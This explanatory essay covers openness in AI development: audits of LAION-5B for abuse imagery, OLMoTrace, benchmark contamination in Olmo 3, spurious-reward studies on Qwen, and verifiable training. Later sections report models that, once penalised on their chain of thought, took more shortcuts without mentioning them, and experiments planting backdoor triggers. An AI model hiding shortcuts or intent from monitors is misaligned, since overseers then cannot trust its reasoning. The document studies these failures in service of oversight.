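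A random sample of a dataset can easily miss very rare material. LAION-5B, a collection of about 5.8 billion image links from the German non-profit LAION, helped train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). A random 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would contain about one of the validated instances on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

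Thiel had to search where the images were likely to be without looking at them, since American law makes it a crime to view or seek out such material, so he used hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so an auditor can test for a match without opening the files.

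Thiel described the search for child sexual abuse images in LAION's dataset in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). LAION had scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel sent the links with the worst scores to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the pictures itself. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, confirmed the matches. Thiel then used the confirmed images to find similar ones by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what a picture shows. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those were also matches. To find abuse images that might be missing from the hash lists, Thiel used a classifier from the child-safety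 group Thorn and passed its top results to the Canadian centre.

A targeted search like this gives only a minimum count. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were already dead, though the images they pointed to may have been online when developers trained on them. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the search found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removing 2,236 matching links. LAION calls that number an upper bound and says it refutes the higher estimates. But it is an upper bound only on links to material that those organisations already knew about. The comparison also relied on exact hashes, which miss resized images,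 so Thiel's guess remains possible.

Both discoveries came long after the datasets were released. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool two years after its release, by which time users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. 404 Media found that a user had reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B in August 2022, 16 months before Thiel's report, and waited seven months for an answer. Thiel's investigation took only about three months. Publishing a dataset makes an audit possible, but someone must still have the time, the tools and, for some material, the legal permission to do it.

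### Tracing an answer back to its source

Tracing takes something a model has written and looks for the same words in the model's training text, whereas a dataset audit starts from a suspicion about the data. A plain search through trillions of tokens would be too slow, so Liu and colleagues use infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the text in advance.

Infini-gram lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by its suffix, which is the text from that position to the end. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other in the list, much as words with the same first letters are in a dictionary. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase and repeats. This takes only about 42 steps, even with 4.6 trillion tokens. The number of entries whose suffixes begin with the phrase is the number of times it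 occurs.

OLMoTrace applies this to a model's answers. It finds the longest run of tokens starting at each position in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. One lookup per position is enough because the index is sorted, so the closest match is next to where the rest of the answer would be if the corpus contained it. The program drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products (23 runs for an answer of 458 tokens), which tend to be long and unusual. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how similar their wording is to the conversation.

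In a test on 98 conversations, finding the runs and documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a single machine without specialised AI chips. In one example, an OLMo model had correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and the line in its answer calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the model's output. The model might have produced the same line without that document, and if it learned the method from a document that described it in different words, that document would not appear among the matches. The matches also aren't always relevant. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3.

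Small changes of wording also make the true source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each new name breaks the run of identical text.

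### Test questions in the training data

Searches for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can also miss paraphrases because they mostly rely on exact matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used an index that finds exact copies to locate benchmark questions in web-scale datasets, along with the web pages they came from. Developers' own filters also mostly look for runs of identical words.

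Because Olmo 3's training data is open, a team led by Arb Research could measure how common "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions are in it (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*). These are training items that set the same task as a test question in different words, or a broader task that includes it. The team computed embeddings for all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days on eight H100 chips. For two programming benchmarks, they then had a Gemini model judge up to 100 of the closest matches to each question in each dataset. When checked against 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the Gemini model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicates, so the counts are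 probably too low.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Ai2's own decontamination method removed 5.83% of the duplicates the researchers had found for CodeForces and 0.10% of those for MBPP. All the standard methods together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. The researchers also found that the reinforcement learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reported scores. Ai2 has since fixed this mistake.

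The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds, because any large collection of Python code will include programs that do some of its exercises, such as flattening a nested list. To find out whether the duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned a general skill. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

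| Benchmark | Other half, before | After exact copies | After reworded copies | Related benchmark, before | Related benchmark, after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Training Olmo 3 on rewordings of 125 MuSR questions raised its score on the other 125 by about 20 points, but not its score on a related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, since the model seems to have learned the benchmark rather than the skill. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, so the lack of a gain there is weak evidence. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help at all. With MBPP, the score on the related test rose by nearly 12 points, which looks more like learning to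 program.

These tests used more duplicates than the researchers had found in the data, so they also tried a rate closer to the real one. Of the 0.1% of training items most similar to a given MBPP question, about 40% were true duplicates, which is 4 in every 10,000 of all training items. The researchers mixed rewordings of MuSR questions into ordinary training data at that rate. Compared with training on clean data, scores on the untouched half of MuSR were 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

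The experiment shows that paraphrases can inflate a score by ten points, but it doesn't show that they inflated Olmo 3's reported scores by that much. The duplication rate came from MBPP, and the researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, one benchmark made up 5% of the training mix. Part of Olmo 3's gap also came from the clean model getting worse as training went on.

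Ai2's own tests also gave mixed results. *Olmo 3* reports that removing contaminated data lowered some scores and left others unchanged. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data without improving the model's performance on it.

Developers can miss paraphrased test questions even when they are watching the scores. The developers of Soofi S, an open German–English model, deliberately trained it on paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that they later discovered material from the science test GPQA had got in too. The scores had climbed slowly during training, as they would if the model were really improving. The developers now check each source dataset against a list of permitted parts and screen the final mix for overlapping runs of words. The source check should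 help, but the same kind of screening caught few paraphrases in Olmo 3.

When the data is private, outsiders can only guess from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a text. Researchers also need open data to test their methods for guessing, because they must know what the model was trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides such a test using data from three stages of OLMo 2's training. It leaves out arXiv papers and one collection of mathematical proofs and code, because removing texts that overlapped with the training data left none for comparison.

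Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists the Arb Research study among four pieces of outside research that it says required a fully open model. That is fair for the contamination study. It also seems fair for a study of how models reason about drug names, apparently *What's in a Name?* (2026), which counted how often each name occurred in Olmo 3's training data. Some names never occurred, so a model that answers questions about those drugs must rely on something else, such as a familiar ending in the name.

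The claim is weaker for the other two. Ai2's description of work on knowledge cutoffs matches *Dated Data*, which needed the training data only for its explanation. Ai2 also mentions research on bias in clinical uses, probably *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). That study found that OLMo-7B-Instruct stores a patient's gender in a small part of its activations and race across a wider part. Researchers could run the same experiment on any open-weight model.

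### What publishing the data costs

A public dataset helps people who want to invade others' privacy as much as it helps auditors. CommonPool's face annotations let users blur people, but they also show exactly where the faces are, and users can turn the blurring off. The curators meant the dataset for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. Copies of a photo may also keep circulating after someone takes it down from the web. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset. LAION removed some of them, but this didn't affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

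Even if a photo is on a public website, others might not be allowed to use it for training. Hong and colleagues point out that European privacy law still protects such images, while California's law exempts some information that people have made public themselves. In their sample, 19% of the broken links failed because the website blocked access, but the dataset still contained the captions and addresses.

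Cleaning a dataset can also re-expose illegal material. If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had ended an early hope of finding the images and taking them out. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, so that a comparison reveals little. Users of the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal. But this doesn't remove the models already trained on the old dataset. When Thiel spoke, there were probably thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Thiel knew of no platform that had taken any down because of the report.

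The copyright risk falls mainly on the developer, and the best-known example involves the Books3 dataset. Meta listed Books3 among the training sources in its 2023 paper on the first Llama models. That July, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that list. Meta published its Llama 2 paper later the same month and did not name the datasets it used. Some people conclude that developers now disclose less because of the lawsuit.

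Lawsuits probably gave developers another reason for a secrecy they already favoured. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before writers sued the company. OpenAI had already declined to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and Mistral's chief executive also blamed competition for the company's silence. Still, lawsuits do give developers an incentive to disclose less. Artists and Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose use of LAION's data was public, and Thiel observed that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. Withholding the information is an imperfect defence, since researchers have recovered nearly whole books from weights alone, but it still protects a developer whose model has memorised little.

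Auditors worry that their work could make developers more secretive. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they note that most developers were secretive already. Spiesberger and colleagues could find contamination in Olmo 3 only because Ai2 had published the data, and they warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". A developer that doesn't publish its data avoids such criticism, even though its data may well be worse.

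### Searching without handing over a copy

Developers could reduce these drawbacks by letting outsiders search the data without publishing it. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company such as OpenAI could run the index on its own servers and answer outsiders' queries. An author could check whether a book was in the data, and an evaluator could look for a test question.

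An index can still leak text. OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens around each match and up to 500 on request, so a user might piece a document together from overlapping searches. The index behind *Infini-gram mini* can reconstruct passages without the original text, so sharing the index files would come close to sharing the corpus. LAION's old search tool helped people find their own photos, but it could also have helped a stalker find them. A developer could return only the number of matches, which would let users check whether a test question appears in the data but often not whether a match is harmless.

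More seriously, a phrase search could not have supported the main audits described here, because Hong and colleagues needed a random sample and Spiesberger and colleagues needed to compare texts by meaning. Both teams could have worked in a secure room, where researchers run their own software on the data and take away only the results. A similar arrangement already exists for the most sensitive material. 404 Media describes two Purdue University researchers with law enforcement status who can study abuse images only inside a guarded police facility.

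Letting outsiders inspect training data in a secure room protects the people the data describes better than a public download does. But the developer decides who gets in, so a second team can repeat the work only if the developer admits it too. Visitors would also need some assurance that the files in the room are the ones used for training. When the corpus, code and weights are all public, outsiders can at least partly test this by training a smaller model on the same data.

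## Training recipes and checkpoints: finding what caused a behaviour

A researcher who wants to train a smaller model on a developer's data also needs the training recipe. A complete recipe covers the data mixture, filtering and rewards, as well as details such as how much text the model processes before each weight update, who or what grades its answers during post-training, and what the grader can see.

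In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full recipe for a small language model from the company Gensyn. Two-thirds of the training text came from general web pages, 13.3% from educational pages, 12% from code and 8% from science and mathematics. They kept only educational pages that scored at least 3 for educational value, about a quarter of that source. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, rose over the first 667 steps and then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak. A single random seed, 42, determined every random choice, including the order of the documents.

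Training recipes can also describe what went wrong. Gensyn trained the model with 8-bit numbers to save time, and at first let the software learn how coarsely to round the weights. Training became unstable after about 2,000 steps, and the team replaced components one at a time until it found the cause. The final code recalculates the rounding at every step. Someone who read only that code would not learn that the standard method had failed.

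### Changing one ingredient and training again

Finished models usually differ in several ways. If one model knows less about viruses than another, the cause could be its data, its size or its safety training, and testing the two models won't show which. Researchers can find the cause by training models that differ in only one of these factors and comparing them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to find out whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology is harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, they filtered the data using a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42%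 of the documents from the main run and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated a little of the remaining text.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

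In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing material. They fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, and the filtered models remained resistant. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models.

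Because the models had the same design and amount of training, the filtering very likely caused the difference. Filtering has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still answer when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The questions also measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

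O'Brien and colleagues didn't need any company's recipe for the experiment because they started from a public dataset. They note that several leading developers say they filter hazardous material from pretraining data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular company's filter works, even though they know filtering can work.

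### Random rewards and Qwen's unknown data

Researchers can also change the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues changed only what earned a reward. Their main model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before this training. The table shows the change after 300 training steps.

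| Reward | What earned it | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, though, random rewards did little or lowered scores.

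Shao and colleagues looked for a difference in how the models worked. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 35% without. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. The researchers then made models start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6 points.

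In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each round can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% or fall to 0.8%. A token with a probability of 90% can reach only the lower limit, because the upper one would be above 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally, but for likely tokens clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so the model's existing habits grow stronger. When the researchers turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, though single runs still rose or fell by chance.

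Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen learned the habit from pretraining data with many worked solutions in code, but they could not check because Alibaba has not published that data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) soon proposed a rival explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none on a benchmark released after Qwen. They concluded that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data, and that random rewards merely helped the model recall the answers.

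To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily raised Qwen's score on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that the standard chat format lowers the Qwen base model's starting score, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model learning the format.

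The evidence that MATH-500 leaked is strong, but it is less clear that the leak explains the gains. Long strings of arithmetic differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, and a habit of writing code may not help equally with both. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

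With Qwen's pretraining data, outsiders could within days have counted the solutions written in code and searched for the MATH-500 problems, and they would probably have found both. To find out which mattered more, they would then have had to train models without one or the other, following Alibaba's recipe closely enough for the result to apply to Qwen.

### Using checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared

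Intermediate checkpoints let outsiders narrow down the cause of a behaviour without running the training themselves. If the behaviour is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, something in the training between them probably produced it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used this method on the random-reward puzzle. They took checkpoints from throughout OLMo 2 7B's training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated school arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. Ai2 then moved to mid-training, which uses a smaller, curated data mix. Just 5 billion tokens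 into that stage, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

The later checkpoint also started with a higher score, so it might have gained more only because the random rewards were reinforcing better answers. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, it gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The difference must therefore lie partly in the weights.

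These gains are erratic. Only four of the eight runs at the best checkpoint improved dramatically, and random rewards added more than 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. At one, they lowered the score by 11.8 points. Wu and colleagues saw similar instability with Qwen when they used random rewards on fresh problems. The result depends heavily on which checkpoint and problems researchers choose, which may also help explain why Shao and colleagues found no benefit for OLMo 2.

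Newly generated problems rule out verbatim leaks as the cause, but the mid-training data could contain many similar problems. Outsiders can check, because Ai2 has published that data. The checkpoints show that something changed early in mid-training, but this stage usually involves more than new data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, developers also reset the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. To separate the effects of the new data and the new learning rate, someone would have to rerun mid-training with only one of them changed.

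Checkpoints can also reveal differences that benchmark scores don't show. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace than pretraining because the model writes much of the text it learns from. A developer could publish its training problems, code and starting weights without publishing the answers that earned rewards. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows why those answers matter. The researchers taught a small Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten examples and then by giving extra reward to some of its early answers. In one run, removing the answers given extra reward from training lowered the score for this behaviour by 0.35,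 to about 0.65. Removing randomly chosen answers had no such effect. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the behaviour. An outsider studying a real product would need the developer's saved answers and the reward for each.

### Accidents that only the developer could report

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of other models, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This works only if training gives the model no incentive to hide those signs. If graders have access to the chain of thought during training and penalise bad intentions in it, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Many developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from graders.

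In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while training several recent models, it had accidentally let some of the models that graded answers read the chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that saw a draft of OpenAI's account before publication, assesses it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the problem with a new automatic system that scanned its past training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

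OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same result on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

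Redwood mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of its extra concern about deploying the models. It still worried about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader punished it only in those attempts. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, which would fit a rate of 1%.) OpenAI's measurements could easily miss an effect that small, but in a large enough training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed such admissions.

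Whether 15 in a million is a lot depends on how many attempts there were. OpenAI did not publish the scale of its reinforcement learning, which it treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood called that scale the most important fact missing from the post. OpenAI also reported experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. All but one had more affected samples than any released model. The results are reassuring about the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but less so about rare admissions of bad intent. Redwood judged that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

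Google described a similar accident in October 2026 in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's (2026) *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the written reasoning. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

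An outsider with only the final weights of Google's model could have given it tasks that invite shortcuts and found that it failed to mention about a third of the shortcuts it took. But many models do this to some degree, so the result would not have suggested a mistake. With earlier checkpoints, the outsider could have seen the share of unmentioned shortcuts rise during training. To connect that rise to the penalty, the outsider would also have needed to know that the penalty covered the reasoning, and to have a second run for comparison.

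In OpenAI's case, the weights would probably have revealed nothing, because OpenAI could not find a clear effect on the models even when it knew what to look for. It discovered the mistake by checking its training records. Well-informed outsiders had not suspected it. Redwood Research had praised OpenAI in an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training. Redwood noted that OpenAI's models, including the older o3, seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. That was reasonable evidence about o3, but it could not show what inputs OpenAI's graders would receive in later training runs.

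### Checking a training run one step at a time

A published recipe is only the developer's account of how the model was trained. A developer could release a dataset and a recipe but also train on extra documents without disclosing them. Retraining would not expose this, because the new weights would differ slightly from the originals even if the developer had disclosed everything.

The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits each sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. These differences build up over thousands of training steps, so an auditor whose weights don't match can't tell whether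 rounding or a hidden document caused the mismatch.

Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B to remove this ambiguity. Their software performs every calculation in a fixed order, so it gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the data files, so it stays the same however many machines are used. Gensyn trained the model in 80,957 steps and published a hash of the training state for each. It also released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

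To check a training step, an auditor loads the model's state from just before it and the text used in it. The audit program then repeats the work of Gensyn's 48 chips one at a time on a single machine, and adds up the results in the same order as the original cluster. It updates the weights and checks that the hash of the result matches the published one.

One person cannot realistically check the whole run. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for their own hardware, a single H100 chip would take about 15 minutes to check a typical step and about 2.4 years to check them all. A home computer would be slower. The researchers therefore propose that many users each certify a few steps until every step is covered.

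Auditing only some of the steps can miss tampering, because each audit verifies only its own step. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. If a developer had tampered with one step, users who checked 10,000 different steps at random would have only a 12% chance of finding it. Widespread tampering would take far fewer checks to catch. If 1% of the steps were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A complete audit also requires trust that the volunteers ran the checks they reported.

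If every step passes, the released weights must have come from the published data and code, with nothing added. Even a detailed recipe cannot prove this. The data could still be harmful, since someone could have planted a backdoor in the public web pages that Gensyn used, but auditors would know they had the right data to search. Donaghy and colleagues describe their calculation software as proprietary, which is a weakness in a project meant to replace trust in the developer. An independently written version that gave the same hashes would be more convincing.

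With this method, training on Gensyn's cluster ran about five times slower than with standard software and took 29.5 days. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has about 250 times as many weights, and Alibaba has trained Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens, 90 times as many. OPEN-1B is also weak for its size, averaging 25.4 on a group of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as much text, scores 31.9.

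More importantly, the audit covers only pretraining. The accidents at OpenAI and Google happened during reinforcement learning, where an auditor would also have to reproduce the model's attempts and the grader's scores exactly. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done for a large model.

### Cost, and what smaller disclosures could do

Developers keep recipes private mainly because competitors could use them. A rival that knows which data mixture worked and which ideas failed can skip months of expensive experiments. The list of failed runs is especially valuable to competitors for this reason, and it is also among the most useful parts of a recipe for outsiders who want to know why a developer made a choice. Weights are different because a rival can use them without learning how to make a better model.

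Few outsiders can afford to retrain a model, even with the full recipe. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so each model in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed roughly 16,000 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would need a hundred times as many hours, and a fair comparison takes at least two models.

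Researchers can often learn enough from small models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) controlled the starting model, the prompts and the rewards in a simple artificial task. It found that the effect of random rewards depended entirely on the choice of prompts, and that a broad range of prompts led to a catastrophic loss of ability. The experiment did not require Qwen's recipe, and it gives researchers a specific effect to test for in larger models.

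But small experiments can give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information about biology to their training data because Anthropic had reported success with a similar idea in a proof of concept. In their larger experiment, this worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' knowledge. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, so a team that tested only small models might have missed the effect. A small replication is good evidence that a cause can produce a behaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in a particular commercial model.

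A developer could help answer questions about a particular model by disclosing one relevant part of the recipe. Redwood suggested one number that would have helped it judge OpenAI's mistake: the average difference between rewards from graders that saw the chain of thought and rewards from graders that did not, divided by the usual spread of rewards. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this ratio. Developers could also routinely state what their graders reward, what the graders can see, and what share of training any mistake affected, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their own mistakes.

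Outsiders would still have to take the number on trust, and they would need to know which number to ask for. Redwood could ask because OpenAI had already found the mistake and decided to publish it. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions about the draft before publishing it. But Redwood never learned the scale of the training run, which would have helped it judge how much harm a rarely triggered penalty could do.

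## Code and system prompts: checking how a system was built and instructed

OpenAI's training software mistakenly passed the chain of thought to the graders. An outsider with that software and its settings might have spotted the mistake. Developers write several kinds of code, and each lets outsiders check different things. Nobel and colleagues distinguish training code from inference code. Evaluation code and application code are also useful to outside reviewers.

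| Kind of code | What it does | What a reader can learn | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Turns data into weights | What training can reward or penalise, and what the graders can see | The data and settings, to know what happened in a given run, and the weights, to see the result |
| Inference code | Loads the weights and computes outputs | The model's structure and how it picks each token | The weights, to get any meaningful output |
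| Evaluation code | Puts test questions to the model and grades the answers | What counts as a right answer | The weights, to repeat the test |
| Application code | Connects the model to users, filters and tools | What the product collects and which checks it can apply | The live settings, and the weights of the model and any learned filters |

Evaluation code contains easily overlooked choices that can affect a model's score. For a multiple-choice question, one program might compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full written answers. Suppose the right answer is five tokens long and the model gives each token 70%, or about 17% for the whole answer. A wrong answer with two tokens at 50% each gets 25%. Unless the second program corrects for length, it marks the model wrong, while the first may mark it right, even though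 neither program has a bug. Anyone with the evaluation code can find such a choice, but they also need the model to measure its effect on a score. CAISI could measure how much Z.ai's mathematics prompt raised GLM-5.2's scores because it had the weights.

### Twitter's 2023 release

The best-known case of code released largely without weights or data is a recommendation system. On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that fills its "For You" feed. For each post, the system predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on, then combines the predictions:

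score = Σ (ranking weight × probability of the action)

Twitter's staff choose the weights in its ranking formula, whereas a model's weights are set by training. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the formula was the most important thing Twitter had revealed. But it wasn't in the code, he explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter changes these weights often, so it keeps them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

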